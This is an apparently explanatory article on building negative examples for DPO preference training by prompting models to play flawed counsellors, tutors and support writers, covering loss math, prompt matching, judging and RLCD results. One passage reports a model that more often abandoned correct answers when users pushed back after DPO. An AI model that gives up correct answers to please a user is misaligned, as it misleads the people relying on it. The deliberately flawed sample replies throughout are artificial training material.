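# Scripted flawed personas as a source of negative examples for training AI assistants

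## Preference pairs and where their rejected replies come from

Preference training comes late in the making of an AI assistant, when the language model can already hold a conversation. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, mark the better reply in each pair, and adjust the model to make replies like the better one more likely and replies like the other less likely. They therefore need bad replies as well as good ones. One way to get bad replies is to write a script that instructs a language model to play an assistant, counsellor or tutor with one particular fault, and to use whatever it writes as the rejected reply.

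### Why a trainer wants bad examples

*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) studies AI counsellors in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that works with a client's mixed feelings about change instead of arguing against them. In one example, a client who came to a counsellor about his drinking now plays it down. He says he doesn't chug beers: "I have five or six throughout the entire evening." A good reply might be: "Spread over a whole evening, it doesn't feel like much to you. What made you want to talk about it today?" A counsellor who gives in might say that he clearly has things under control and ask about his weekend. One who lectures might tell him that six beers is a binge and that he needs to cut down before he wrecks his health.

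Developers can teach the first reply through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate many replies like it. This raises the probability of each word in the good reply but doesn't penalize any particular bad reply. Because the good reply and the lecture are both short, conversational and about this man's beer, training that makes the first more likely can make the second more likely too.

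In *ORPO* (2024), Hong, Lee and Thorne fine-tuned OPT-350M, a very small language model, on only the chosen replies from a dialogue dataset and tracked the probability of the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected replies became more probable together, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than the chosen ones. This was a pilot on one model, but the training objective doesn't penalize rejected replies, whatever the model's size.

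Much larger models can stop gaining from imitation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes one that got worse when it was fine-tuned further on reasoning written by another model, Qwen3 32B. The developers then paired those same texts with even poorer ones and trained the model to prefer the better text in each pair, which improved it. The idea, called delta learning, is that a pair's value depends mainly on the difference in quality between its two replies and much less on how good either one is.

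### The policy, the pair and the loss

The *policy* is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The prompt includes the conversation so far and usually a *system prompt*, an instruction that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role ("you are a counsellor speaking with a client about alcohol"). The *generator* is the model that writes the training examples, and it may be the policy or a different model. A *preference pair* is two replies to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The rejected reply is the pair's *negative*. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, used to measure how far the policy has moved.

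Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method of that name, DPO for short. It trains the policy on preference pairs, and it scores each reply by a ratio of two probabilities:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ stands for the probability that the policy assigns to reply $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's probability. A ratio of 2 means that the reply has become twice as likely since training began. Training minimises this loss:

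$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen reply and $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The first logarithm inside the round brackets measures how much more likely the chosen reply has become, and the second does the same for the rejected reply. The function $\sigma$ maps their scaled difference to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as that number approaches 1. Each training step uses the gradient of this loss to make the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely.

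The constant $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to lower the loss by a given amount. A larger $\beta$ requires a smaller shift in the probabilities, so the policy stays closer to the reference model.

The formula follows from a short derivation. DPO assumes the older Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers one reply to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. If a policy maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model, then the reward of any reply equals $\beta \log (\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels that term and leaves exactly the expression inside $\sigma$. DPO can therefore use probability ratios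 in place of rewards, without training a separate reward model.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0, and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the good reply to the drinker and halves that of the lecture, the expression becomes 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.69. Applying $\sigma$ gives two thirds, and the loss on the pair drops to about 0.41.

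That inner expression, the *reward margin*, measures how much further the policy has moved towards the chosen reply than towards the rejected one, relative to the reference model. *Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists both among the metrics the software logs during training, so they are often a developer's first sign that training is working.

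Reward margin and reward accuracy are easy to over-interpret. The same margin of 0.69 results if training halves the probability of the good reply and cuts that of the lecture to an eighth. Hugging Face notes that in practice DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected replies less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely. A positive margin also doesn't mean that the good reply is now more likely than the bad one. If the reference model gave the lecture a hundred times the probability of the good reply, and the policy gives it fifty times, the pair still counts as correct. Most importantly, both figures are calculated from texts already in the dataset, not from replies the policy writes, so a counsellor with a reward accuracy of 80% can still lecture as often as it did before training.

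Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, uses the pairs to train a separate reward model that can score any reply. The policy generates new replies during training, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to produce replies that score well, again with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Standard DPO doesn't generate new replies, so the policy learns only from those already in the dataset, which makes their source important.

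### Five sources of a rejected reply

Rafailov and colleagues outline a method in which both replies in a pair come from the reference model and people mark the one they prefer. Many datasets are built differently. *DCRM* (2025) sorts them by whether the two replies share a source, and by whether a reward model picks the preferred reply or the developer chooses it in advance based on what is known about the sources. A developer has five main options for the rejected reply.

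One way to get a rejected reply is to have a person write it. The SHP dataset, for example, holds 385,000 preferences between human-written answers, according to the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024). But human writing is expensive, and a developer who pays for experts may prefer to have them write the chosen replies. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the chosen reply in 91% of the 5,386 pairs, while several models supplied rejected ones.

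Using a weaker model to write the rejected replies is much cheaper. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes 125,000 of the pairs used to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply in them, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. No one has to label the pairs, because the larger model's reply is always treated as the better one. But the developer gives up control over what is wrong with the rejected replies, which will have whatever flaws the small model happens to produce.

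Making the rejected reply by corrupting a good answer lets a developer control how the two differ. The developer can change a figure in a worked sum, or delete the sentence in which a counsellor acknowledges that the decision belongs to the client, and leave the rest almost unchanged. The risk is introducing an artificial mistake that no model would make.

A model playing a flawed persona falls somewhere between these sources. The *flawed persona prompt* specifies the fault, as when Chen and colleagues asked for a counsellor who is "conflict-avoidant and approval-seeking", and the model writes a fluent reply that shows it. Such a reply is a *scripted negative*. The developer can generate any number of them, including examples of faults that the policy rarely shows.

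The last source of rejected replies is the policy's own failures. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on AI agents for long research tasks, had its model attempt each task several times, then paired each of the two best-scoring attempts with each of the two worst. After discarding ties, this gave about 21,000 pairs. These faults are certainly ones the model has, but finding them takes work. A person or a scoring program has to sort the policy's failures from its successes, and collecting a rare failure takes a lot of sampling.

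### On-policy, off-policy and the gap between them

Researchers call data *on-policy* when the policy itself produced it and *off-policy* when it came from any other distribution, but they differ on how strictly to take "itself". Gao and colleagues count only replies that the policy writes at the training step that uses them, so even samples from the starting model become off-policy after the first update. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts replies from a recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from a little earlier. The looser sense suits DPO better because developers commonly generate the whole dataset before training begins. In this looser sense, an *on-policy negative* is a failed reply that the developer samples from the policy under its ordinary prompt.

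A rejected reply can be off-policy even when the model being trained wrote it, because a policy is a distribution over replies *given a prompt*, and a persona prompt changes that distribution. Suppose a developer tells the model to play a counsellor who gives in. The model then samples the rejected reply $y_l$ from $\pi_\theta(y\mid x')$, where $x'$ contains the persona prompt. But the developer wants to change how the model behaves as a normal counsellor, so the pair goes into the dataset under the ordinary prompt $x$. DPO therefore uses $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, the probability that the model would give this reply without the persona prompt, which may be thousands of times smaller than its probability with it.

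Researchers can measure this kind of distance for replies from other models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) used 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to compare the probabilities that several starting policies assigned to their own samples and to the dataset's replies. Every policy assigned higher probabilities to its own samples. This expected result confirms that a policy can be unlikely to produce a borrowed reply even when that reply is well written.

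A policy's *failure profile* is how often each kind of failure appears in its own, unscripted replies. These profiles can be very uneven. In the counselling study, Qwen2.5-7B confronted resisting clients in 60% of its sampled replies and gave in to them in 3%. If a dataset had equal numbers of scripted replies that confront the client and scripted replies that give in, half its negative examples would show a failure this model rarely produces.

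The *distribution gap* is the broader difference between scripted failures and the policy's own, in frequency, wording and the situations that trigger them. A scripted lecturer may say "you need to stop drinking" to every client, while the policy's real lectures are phrased as leading questions and appear only when a client mentions his health. The term is adapted from *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which describes a "distributional gap" between the model that supplied the preference data and the model in training. DPO's loss treats a pair the policy might well have written and a pair it would almost never write as equally important, so *WPO* tested weighting pairs by their probability under the current policy. Weighting by the rejected reply alone kept most of the benefit, but weighting by the chosen reply alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings.

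That result matters for persona prompts because they supply the rejected replies. However, it comes from general instruction-following, not scripted faults. Of the two models Zhou and colleagues compared, the one with the weaker starting replies did slightly better with borrowed pairs than with on-policy ones. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a page of developer documentation, broadly supports their main finding. It advises starting from a model for which the preference data is already typical, or collecting on-policy preferences.

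Still, training on pairs written by other models can change a model's behaviour, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Blank and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 dropped a correct answer when a user pushed back. The rate rose from 12% before the DPO stage to 32% after it, although they found no overt example of this behaviour in the training pairs. The rate was 35% when they trained only on the pairs that the two Qwen models wrote, and 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs. Olmo 3 had learned a difference between the two Qwen models and applied it in conversations unlike those in the training data.

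Scripted negatives contain faults that a generator was instructed to produce, whereas the difference between two real models is spread thinly over 125,000 pairs. A developer can be fairly confident that training on scripted negatives will teach the policy to rank the good reply above the scripted bad one. It is unclear whether this training also makes the model fail less often when it writes its own replies.

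## How to write a persona prompt that fails in one chosen way

A good flawed persona prompt produces one fault and leaves the rest of the reply as sound as possible. If a developer just tells a model to be a bad counsellor, the reply may be rude, vague, off topic and medically wrong all at once. Training against that reply penalizes all four faults together, and the developer can't tell which of them the policy has learned to avoid. Keeping the rest of the reply sound is harder than producing the fault, and much of the wording in the counselling study's prompts serves that purpose.

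### Two flawed counsellors

Chen and colleagues score each counsellor's reply from 0 to 3 on two scales. *Goal persistence* measures whether the reply keeps the conversation on the change the client came to discuss. *Relational attunement* measures whether it reflects the client's position accurately and respects his right to decide for himself. A good reply scores at least 2 on both. A reply that scores at least 2 on attunement but 0 or 1 on persistence is a *capitulation*, the study's term for giving in. The reverse is a *confrontation*, and a reply that scores 0 or 1 on both is a *collapse*.

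The study has one persona prompt for capitulation and one for confrontation. Each is about ninety words long, and they have nearly the same parts.

| Part | Capitulation | Confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | "simulating a FLAWED counselor response for research on counseling failure modes" | the same |
| Character | "conflict-avoidant and approval-seeking" | takes "the expert-over-client position" |
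| Behaviours | agrees that change is unnecessary or too hard, endorses the client's view, backs off, makes small talk | argues, corrects, persuades with facts, warns, moralizes, gives unrequested advice, subtly shames |
| What stays intact | a warm, supportive tone | the session's goal |
| Limit on exaggeration | none, apart from a note that the failure is not rudeness | "Do not be cartoonishly hostile" |
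| Length | one to four sentences, as in speech | the same |
| Output | the counsellor's reply alone | the same |

Chen and colleagues don't explain each phrase, but most of the reasons are easy to reconstruct from how they score replies.

The research framing makes clear that the flaw is intentional. Without it, a generator trained to be helpful may respond to a request to counsel a drinker badly with a refusal, a disclaimer or a decent reply with one weak sentence in it. The last line of the prompt limits the output to the counsellor's reply because the generator might otherwise introduce its text with "Here is a flawed response" or add a note on what is wrong with it. If such notes stayed in the data, the policy could tell good replies from bad ones from the notes alone, without learning anything about counselling.

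A persona prompt needs both a motive for the character and a list of behaviours. Given only a list, the generator may use the easiest item every time, and small talk is easier to write than a plausible endorsement of someone's drinking. A motive, such as wanting approval, helps it choose the behaviour that suits the conversation. But a motive alone is too loose. A counsellor who dislikes conflict might also do something sensible, such as asking a gentle question, so the list should specify which results of the motive count as the fault.

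The line about what stays intact matters most for the scoring. The capitulation prompt places the failure "in surrendering the goal, not in rudeness", while the confronting counsellor "stays on the session's goal but pursues it coercively". Without these lines, a generator could satisfy either prompt with a reply that is both cold and aimless. Such a reply would be a collapse, but Chen and colleagues wanted training sets that differed only in which of the two opposite failures they penalized.

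One of the study's preference pairs shows the intended separation between persistence and attunement. A client doesn't know where to begin. The chosen reply acknowledges that this can be overwhelming and asks what feels most important to him, and it scores 3 on both scales. The rejected reply includes "You need to set a quit date, ideally within the next week or two". It also scores 3 for persistence, because it keeps to the subject, but 0 for attunement.

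Only the confrontation prompt bans cartoonish hostility, asking instead for someone "plausibly well-meaning". An insulting counsellor would be easy to write and to rank last, but less realistic, because people who lecture others usually think they are helping. The capitulation prompt has no similar limit on exaggeration. It has the counsellor abandon the session's direction "entirely", so the generator is unlikely to produce the milder and perhaps more common failure, in which a counsellor concedes one point too many and never quite returns to the subject.

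The confrontation prompt also supplies two sample phrases, "you need to..." and "you should...". These make the fault concrete, but a generator may reuse them constantly, and a policy trained on the results could learn to avoid those phrases while still lecturing with different ones.

### Matching the good reply in everything else

Such side effects are the subject of a rule from Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, a method that gets both halves of a preference pair from the same model by giving it two contrasting prompts. They set two conditions:

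1. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired attribute.
2. The two prompts should be as similar as possible in surface form.

The first condition makes the two sets of replies differ as much as possible on the attribute the developer cares about, and the second keeps them as similar as possible in every other way.

In Yang and colleagues' harmlessness task, the two prompts can be identical except that one describes the coming reply as harmless and the other as harmful. The description appears in brackets just before the model starts writing. They wrote 16 pairs of these descriptions and drew one pair at random each time so that no single wording would dominate. For a story-outlining task, they ended every prompt with "1." to make both replies start as numbered lists.

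They found that small contrasts in the prompts produced large contrasts in the replies, and they advise that the second condition often deserves more effort than the first. In one of their examples, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. The model's reply to the "harmful" prompt begins, "By all means, please do, even though there's absolutely no justification for the claim." This is clearly the worse of the two replies, but it is also a caricature, since few people who encourage slander mention that it is baseless. Matched prompts therefore don't prevent exaggeration.

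What goes wrong when the prompts don't match follows from the DPO loss. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the logarithm in the loss is a sum over them:

$$\log \rho(y) = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the reply. The sum does not mark which tokens carry the fault. Suppose 900 of 1,000 scripted lectures open with "You know" and none of the chosen replies do. The policy can then widen its reward margin on those 900 pairs just by making "You know" a less likely opening. This raises reward accuracy, but the model may still lecture as much as before.

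This example is plausible. Chen and colleagues print two of their preference pairs in full. Both rejected replies open with "You know" and neither chosen reply does, even though one rejected reply is confrontational and the other gives in. Two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but counting opening words across a whole dataset takes only a minute.

The counselling prompts match only loosely by Yang and colleagues' standard. The prompt for good replies lists principles, summarises the client's goal, bans therapy jargon and allows at most one gentle question. Each persona prompt is a single paragraph without the goal summary. Both kinds of prompt ask for one to four spoken sentences but share little else. Some of the chosen replies also come from real therapists instead of a model.

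*Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) matches its prompts more deliberately. It builds 4,455 preference pairs from Reddit posts by people seeking mental health support. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote both replies to each post. The chosen reply combines advice from the real comments under the post, and the rejected one is written to be unhelpful. Both prompts ask for a casual tone and a similar length (200 to 300 words for the good reply, about 250 for the bad one), supply a style of opening, and ban emojis, hashtags and em dashes.

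Even so, some differences remained. The unhelpful reply must contain at least three suggestions, while the good one may offer only a perspective, so a policy could learn that fewer suggestions are better. The prompt for unhelpful replies also tells GPT-4.1 to avoid clichés such as "honestly" and "frankly", presumably because its bad replies were full of them. The prompt for good replies has no such instruction. If GPT-4.1 uses those words in good replies too, they will now be more common in the chosen replies, which reverses the imbalance instead of removing it.

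Perfect matching isn't always possible, because some faults are differences in surface form. A counsellor who orders clients about will use more commands than one who doesn't, however the prompt is written. The rule is useful for differences unrelated to the fault, such as length, punctuation and stock openings.

### Choosing the fault, or editing it in

The counselling study needed only two faults, and theory supplied both. A developer who wants broader coverage needs some way of choosing among many.

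Chandra and colleagues first tried to build their rejected replies from comments that Reddit users had downvoted, but the votes didn't reliably show whether a comment was relevant. They then drew on the psychology of harmful support to list 11 strategies. Some dismiss the person's distress by invalidating it, minimizing it, covering it with misplaced cheerfulness or explaining it away in spiritual terms. Others attack or belittle the person by undermining them, moralizing, stereotyping them or doubting their competence. The rest are controlling advice, unsolicited advice and turning the conversation to oneself. Each strategy has a definition and an example. GPT-4.1 receives a category, chooses the most unhelpful approach for the post, writes the reply and then reviews it.

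A list like this prevents the generator from failing in the same way 4,455 times, but its categories overlap. The example of invalidation, "You're overreacting. It's not that serious.", also fits minimizing. The general instruction conflicts with some of the categories too, because it demands advice that is "unhelpful, illogical, and non-actionable". The list's example of unsolicited advice, "You should just quit your job and move on", is dangerous because it is actionable. A generator that follows the general instruction closely may produce nonsense where the category requires plausible bad advice.

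*A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (Corbeil, Dada and colleagues, 2025) describes training MediPhi, a small language model for clinical text, on tasks such as summarizing notes and extracting diagnoses. For each of 130,852 good outputs, the researchers picked one of 12 error types at random and had GPT-4o write a version with that error. The types include factual inaccuracy, flawed logic, misinterpretation, ambiguity and spelling mistakes.

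Assigning error types at random lets the developer control the mix of errors, but a type may not suit the output it is assigned to. For example, it is hard to see what "simplistic reasoning" would look like in a list of the drugs in a prescription. Two of the error types, too wordy and too brief, deliberately make the bad output differ in length from the good one, though their opposite effects on average length may partly cancel.

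The model in that pipeline revises an existing output instead of playing a character from scratch. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) takes this idea further by using the smallest edit that would spoil a reply. GPT-5 wrote a good tutor's response to a student's mistake. GPT-4.1 was then instructed to "minimally revise" it so that it failed on one named aspect, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. The five aspects were whether the reply was factually correct, showed that there was a mistake, addressed the student's actual misunderstanding, avoided giving away the answer and was clear. Spoiling each of 5,878 good replies in five ways gave 29,390 pairs.

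In one of their examples, a student working on a problem about a petrol tank sets up the right equation but adds 96 to one side without removing it from the other, and so gets 64 gallons instead of 32. In the good reply, the tutor praises the setup and asks which side gets the 96. In the version that gives away the answer, the tutor works through the algebra and says the tank holds 32 gallons. In the version that misses the student's misunderstanding, the tutor gives a general reminder to combine like terms carefully. Both flawed versions keep the opening "Great setup!" and the friendly tone.

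Minimal edits have an advantage under DPO. When two replies share the same opening, each token in it follows the same text in both replies and so has the same probability ratio. Those terms cancel exactly when the loss subtracts one logarithm from the other, so a shared opening can't serve as a shortcut the way "You know" can. The cancellation ends at the first word that differs, because any matching words after it follow different text.

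Some edits changed more than their intended aspect. The factually wrong version of the petrol reply tells the student that 64 is correct, so it also fails to show that there is a mistake. The version meant to fail only at showing the mistake reads, in full, "Nice work! That's a clever approach." It is far shorter than the original and keeps almost none of its wording. The version meant to be unclear is a good reply, only slightly less detailed than the original.

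When Petukhova and colleagues read through their data, they found that many of the supposedly unclear replies were just paraphrases. They kept those pairs but multiplied their loss by 0.5, which halves their influence on each update. A pair whose rejected reply is as good as the chosen one still teaches the policy an arbitrary preference, but more weakly.

Minimal editing also doesn't suit every fault. It works for giving away an answer, which takes only one extra sentence in an otherwise good reply. But when a counsellor capitulates, the aim of the whole reply changes, and an editor that keeps most of the good reply's wording may also keep its aim. A persona suits faults of attitude or purpose better.

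With either method, the developer has to decide how bad the reply should be, and the published prompts differ widely. Corbeil and colleagues ask for an output that is "marginally worse" and "still seems reasonable at first glance". Petukhova and colleagues want one that "clearly fails", and Chandra and colleagues want the most unhelpful advice available. A subtle fault is closer to the mistakes of a competent assistant, but more of the negatives won't be worse. The label is reliable when the fault is blatant, but the reply is less believable. This tradeoff is one reason to check what the generator wrote.

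### Checking that the script worked

A model told to capitulate doesn't always do so. Chen and colleagues therefore had a second model, from a different family than the generator, score every candidate reply on both scales, and they used those scores to sort the replies into capitulation and confrontation. The separate family matters because language models tend to rate their own text more highly. For the same reason, Chandra and colleagues' review step, in which GPT-4.1 confirms that its own reply is unhelpful, is a weaker check.

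The scoring instructions need testing as well. In the first version of the persistence scale, a reply earned 1 for drifting passively and 2 for keeping the subject alive implicitly. Two judge models often disagreed about which score to give, and their Cohen's kappa on that boundary was only 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues then required the judge to quote the words that keep the subject alive before giving a 2, and agreement rose to 0.60. They measured the two versions on different sets of replies, so the comparison isn't exact, but the change is large, plausibly because the judge now has to point to specific words instead of relying on an impression. This boundary separates good replies from capitulating ones, so a judge that misplaces it will put good replies among the rejected examples.

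A scripted capitulation can follow its persona prompt faithfully and still score 1 for attunement, which makes it a collapse. The prompt asks for warm endorsement of the client's harmful conclusion, but the attunement scale's instructions count that as agreement, not attunement. The judge found 1,097 capitulating replies, 1,469 confronting ones and 436 collapses among 4,909 candidates. Those totals combine scripted replies with real therapists' and the policy's own, so they don't show how often either script succeeds. A developer would want to know that early, in order to rewrite a script that often misses its target before generating more samples with it.

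Chen and colleagues balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected replies in their pairs to within 15% of each other. A developer can check for other differences by trying to guess which reply is the chosen one from its first two words, its punctuation or its number of questions. If a simple rule like that works on most pairs, the prompts have introduced a cue that the policy can use too.

It also helps to have a person or model read whole pairs without the rubric. When an independent model reviewed 20 pairs from the counselling study, it preferred the rejected reply in 4, all of them capitulation pairs with a terse chosen reply. In one, the chosen reply came from a real therapist who was rather directive but kept to the goal, while the rejected reply was warmer but dropped it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to which scale a reader cares about more, not to a labelling mistake. That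 is fair, but it also means that some of their capitulation pairs teach a preference a reasonable reader might not share, though 20 pairs are too few to estimate how many.

A developer can test the persona before using it to write training data. For an assistant that flatters its users, the test could be a set of factual questions where the user insists on a wrong answer. The flattering persona should agree with the user much more often than the same model does under its ordinary prompt, and a milder version should fall in between. The developer should also ask the same questions without the insistent user. If accuracy drops there too, the persona is ignorant as well as agreeable, and its replies will have both faults.

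Chen and colleagues spent about $8 on model calls to generate and score all their data, so a developer can afford to throw away most of what a script produces.

### One negative from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants a capitulating reply to the client who has five or six beers "throughout the entire evening". The chosen reply is the 21-word one from the start: "Spread over a whole evening, it doesn't feel like much to you. What made you want to talk about it today?" On the counselling study's scales, it would probably score 2 for attunement because it reflects his position accurately, and 3 for persistence because its question leads back to the reason he came.

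The developer begins by defining the fault in terms that a judge can check. The reply must drop the subject of drinking, for a persistence score of 0, and must still describe the client's view accurately, for an attunement score of 2. A first prompt asks for a warm counsellor who hates disagreement and lets the subject go. The generator writes:

> You're right, that's really not a lot, and I shouldn't have brought it up! So, any plans for the weekend?

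The length is fine and the subject is gone. But the reply agrees with the client without reflecting anything he said, so a judge would probably give it 1 for attunement. It is a collapse, and the developer discards it. The prompt asked for warmth when it should have asked for an accurate account of the client's view, followed by a change of subject. With that correction, and a line about respecting the client's choices, the next draft reads:

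> Spacing the drinks out makes it feel under control, and what you do about it is completely your call. We can leave the subject alone today, and you can tell me about anything you like.

This does capitulate, but it has 36 words against the chosen reply's 21. It also has a less obvious problem. "It's completely your call" is just what a counsellor in this style ought to tell a client, and it would probably raise the attunement score to 3, above that of the chosen reply. Training against this draft would make that respectful phrase less likely. The developer removes the line about choices, asks for about twenty words, and adds that the reply should end with a question, since the chosen one does. The third draft reads:

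> You pace yourself over the whole evening, so to you it feels under control. What would you rather talk about?

This reply has 20 words. It reflects the client's view about as well as the chosen reply does but then changes the subject, so it would score 2 and 0. The developer accepts it and files the pair under the ordinary counsellor prompt, with no mention of the persona. Both replies are now a reflection followed by an open question, and they differ mainly in whether the question leads back to the client's drinking.

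## Training on pairs labelled by the prompt that produced them

In the drinking example, the developer checked each draft before accepting it. A procedure that takes less work skips this check and labels the reply to the good prompt as chosen and the reply to the bad prompt as rejected, whatever the replies are like. The idea goes back to RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), which Yang and colleagues tested on LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with no training as an assistant. RLCD worked well there, but unlike DPO, it doesn't train the policy directly on the scripted replies, so its success doesn't show whether scripted negatives work under DPO.

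### From two prompts to a trained policy

RLCD starts from conversations that stop where the assistant is about to reply. Yang and colleagues used slightly more than 40,000 of these for harmlessness, a similar number for helpfulness, and 40,000 story premises for a third task, writing outlines. They turned each one into a preference pair in three steps:

1. They made two copies with contrasting descriptions, such as "harmless" and "harmful". In the harmlessness and helpfulness tasks, they gave the assistant's earlier turns the opposite description, so that a "harmless" reply followed "harmful" turns. This increased the contrast.
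2. The language model wrote one reply to each copy.
3. The reply to the "harmless" copy became the chosen one and the other became the rejected one. Nobody scored either reply.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA-7B on all the pairs to make a preference model, which gives any reply a numerical score. Finally, they used those scores to train the policy on its own new replies with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm). They limited this training to 80 steps of 512 replies each because the policy got worse if training went on too long.

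The main comparison was with RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which gets both replies from the same prompt and has a language model judge which is better. For each result below, human raters compared 200 pairs of replies from the two finished policies. The two scores add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

| Task | RLCD against RLAIF, data from LLaMA-7B | RLCD against RLAIF, data from LLaMA-30B |
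|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 4.51 to 4.49 |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 4.76 to 4.24 |

The policy is always LLaMA-7B, and only the model that generates the preference data changes. RLCD has a clear lead when a 7B model generates the data, but the lead almost disappears with a 30B model. In the 30B comparison, GPT-4, which judged 1,000 examples per comparison, preferred RLAIF's outlines 64% of the time. RLCD's lead probably shrinks because a larger model is a better judge, which improves RLAIF's labels, whereas RLCD doesn't use a judge.

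Yang and colleagues also kept RLCD's pairs but had the model that generated them relabel them. When that model was LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With LLaMA-30B the figure fell to 55%, and for outlines GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the relabelled pairs 64% of the time. So LLaMA-7B was better at writing contrasting responses on request than at judging afterwards which was better, but this was much less true of LLaMA-30B. Current models are far better judges than either, so a developer today has less reason to rely on labels from the prompt without checking the responses.

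The bad prompt contributes something. When Yang and colleagues gave RLAIF the good prompt for both replies, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 81% of harmlessness comparisons and 90% of helpfulness ones. They also compared RLCD with context distillation, which only imitates the replies to the good prompt. With 7B data, human raters scored RLCD well above context distillation on helpfulness (5.73 to 3.27) but about the same on harmlessness (4.51 to 4.49). The near tie is surprising, because bad examples might be expected to matter most for harmlessness. GPT-4, however, preferred RLCD on harmlessness 70% of the time. Neither comparison with context distillation isolates the effect of the rejected replies, because that method also replaces reinforcement learning with imitation.

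### Fewer close calls, more accurate labels

When both replies come from the same prompt, they are often about equally good. In the example of the user who wants to make a damaging claim about someone, both of RLAIF's replies went along with the plan. LLaMA-7B still gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, a stronger preference than it showed for most pairs.

Pairs like this are near the *decision boundary*, where one reply is barely better than the other. They can teach a preference model to make fine distinctions if they are labelled correctly, but a weak judge labels them almost at random. RLCD produces fewer of these close pairs and more pairs with a larger difference, which it is more likely to label correctly.

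Yang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simple model. Reply quality varies around the prompt's average with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores each reply with a random error that has the same standard deviation. Given two replies from one prompt, the judge picks the better one 75% of the time. For pairs whose true qualities differ by at most 0.2, this drops to about 53%.

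Now suppose the averages for the good and bad prompts are 3 units apart, and the label depends only on the prompt. The label is then correct for about 98% of all pairs and about 57% of close pairs, slightly above the judge's accuracy on close pairs. But only about 1% of pairs are close, compared with about 11% when both replies come from one prompt. If the averages are far enough apart, the pairs are so easy that the preference model learns little from them.

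LLaMA's real replies were much closer together than that. To check the labels, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human preferences. Its preferences matched RLCD's labels on 54% of harmlessness pairs and 68% of helpfulness pairs from the 7B model, and on 60% and 74% from the 30B model. RLAIF's labels matched less often in all four cases. In the simple model, accuracies of 54% and 74% correspond to averages only about 0.14 and 0.9 units apart. These figures are rough because the separate reward model also makes mistakes, but the descriptions clearly didn't control the replies very well.

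The sample pairs in the appendices include some obvious errors. In one, a user wants more ideas for chips to use in nachos. Given the "helpful" description, LLaMA-7B replied, "What is your purpose?", and given the "unhelpful" one, it suggested nacho cheese chips. RLCD labelled the first reply as chosen.

In another conversation, a user asks how to vandalize a mailbox. LLaMA-30B begins its "harmless" reply with "There are lots of ways I can help you with that", then declines to be specific. In its "harmful" reply, it scolds the user for "unethical, immoral, illegal desires". Those three adjectives also appear together in one of the 16 descriptions of a harmful reply. The model may have treated the description as a topic to write about instead of an instruction to follow. A modern generator trained to follow instructions should make this mistake less often, but it can still miss the intended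 fault. For example, it can produce a collapse when the script calls for a capitulation.

It is harder to explain how such noisy labels produced a good policy. The preference model trained on 7B data picked the human favourite in only 52% of 2,000 human-labelled harmlessness pairs, which is close to chance. Yet human raters judged the resulting policy clearly less harmful than untrained LLaMA, by 5.44 to 3.56. One possible explanation is that the preference model only had to score the policy's replies correctly on average during PPO, and those replies may have been easier to tell apart than the human-labelled pairs.

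### What the policy trains on

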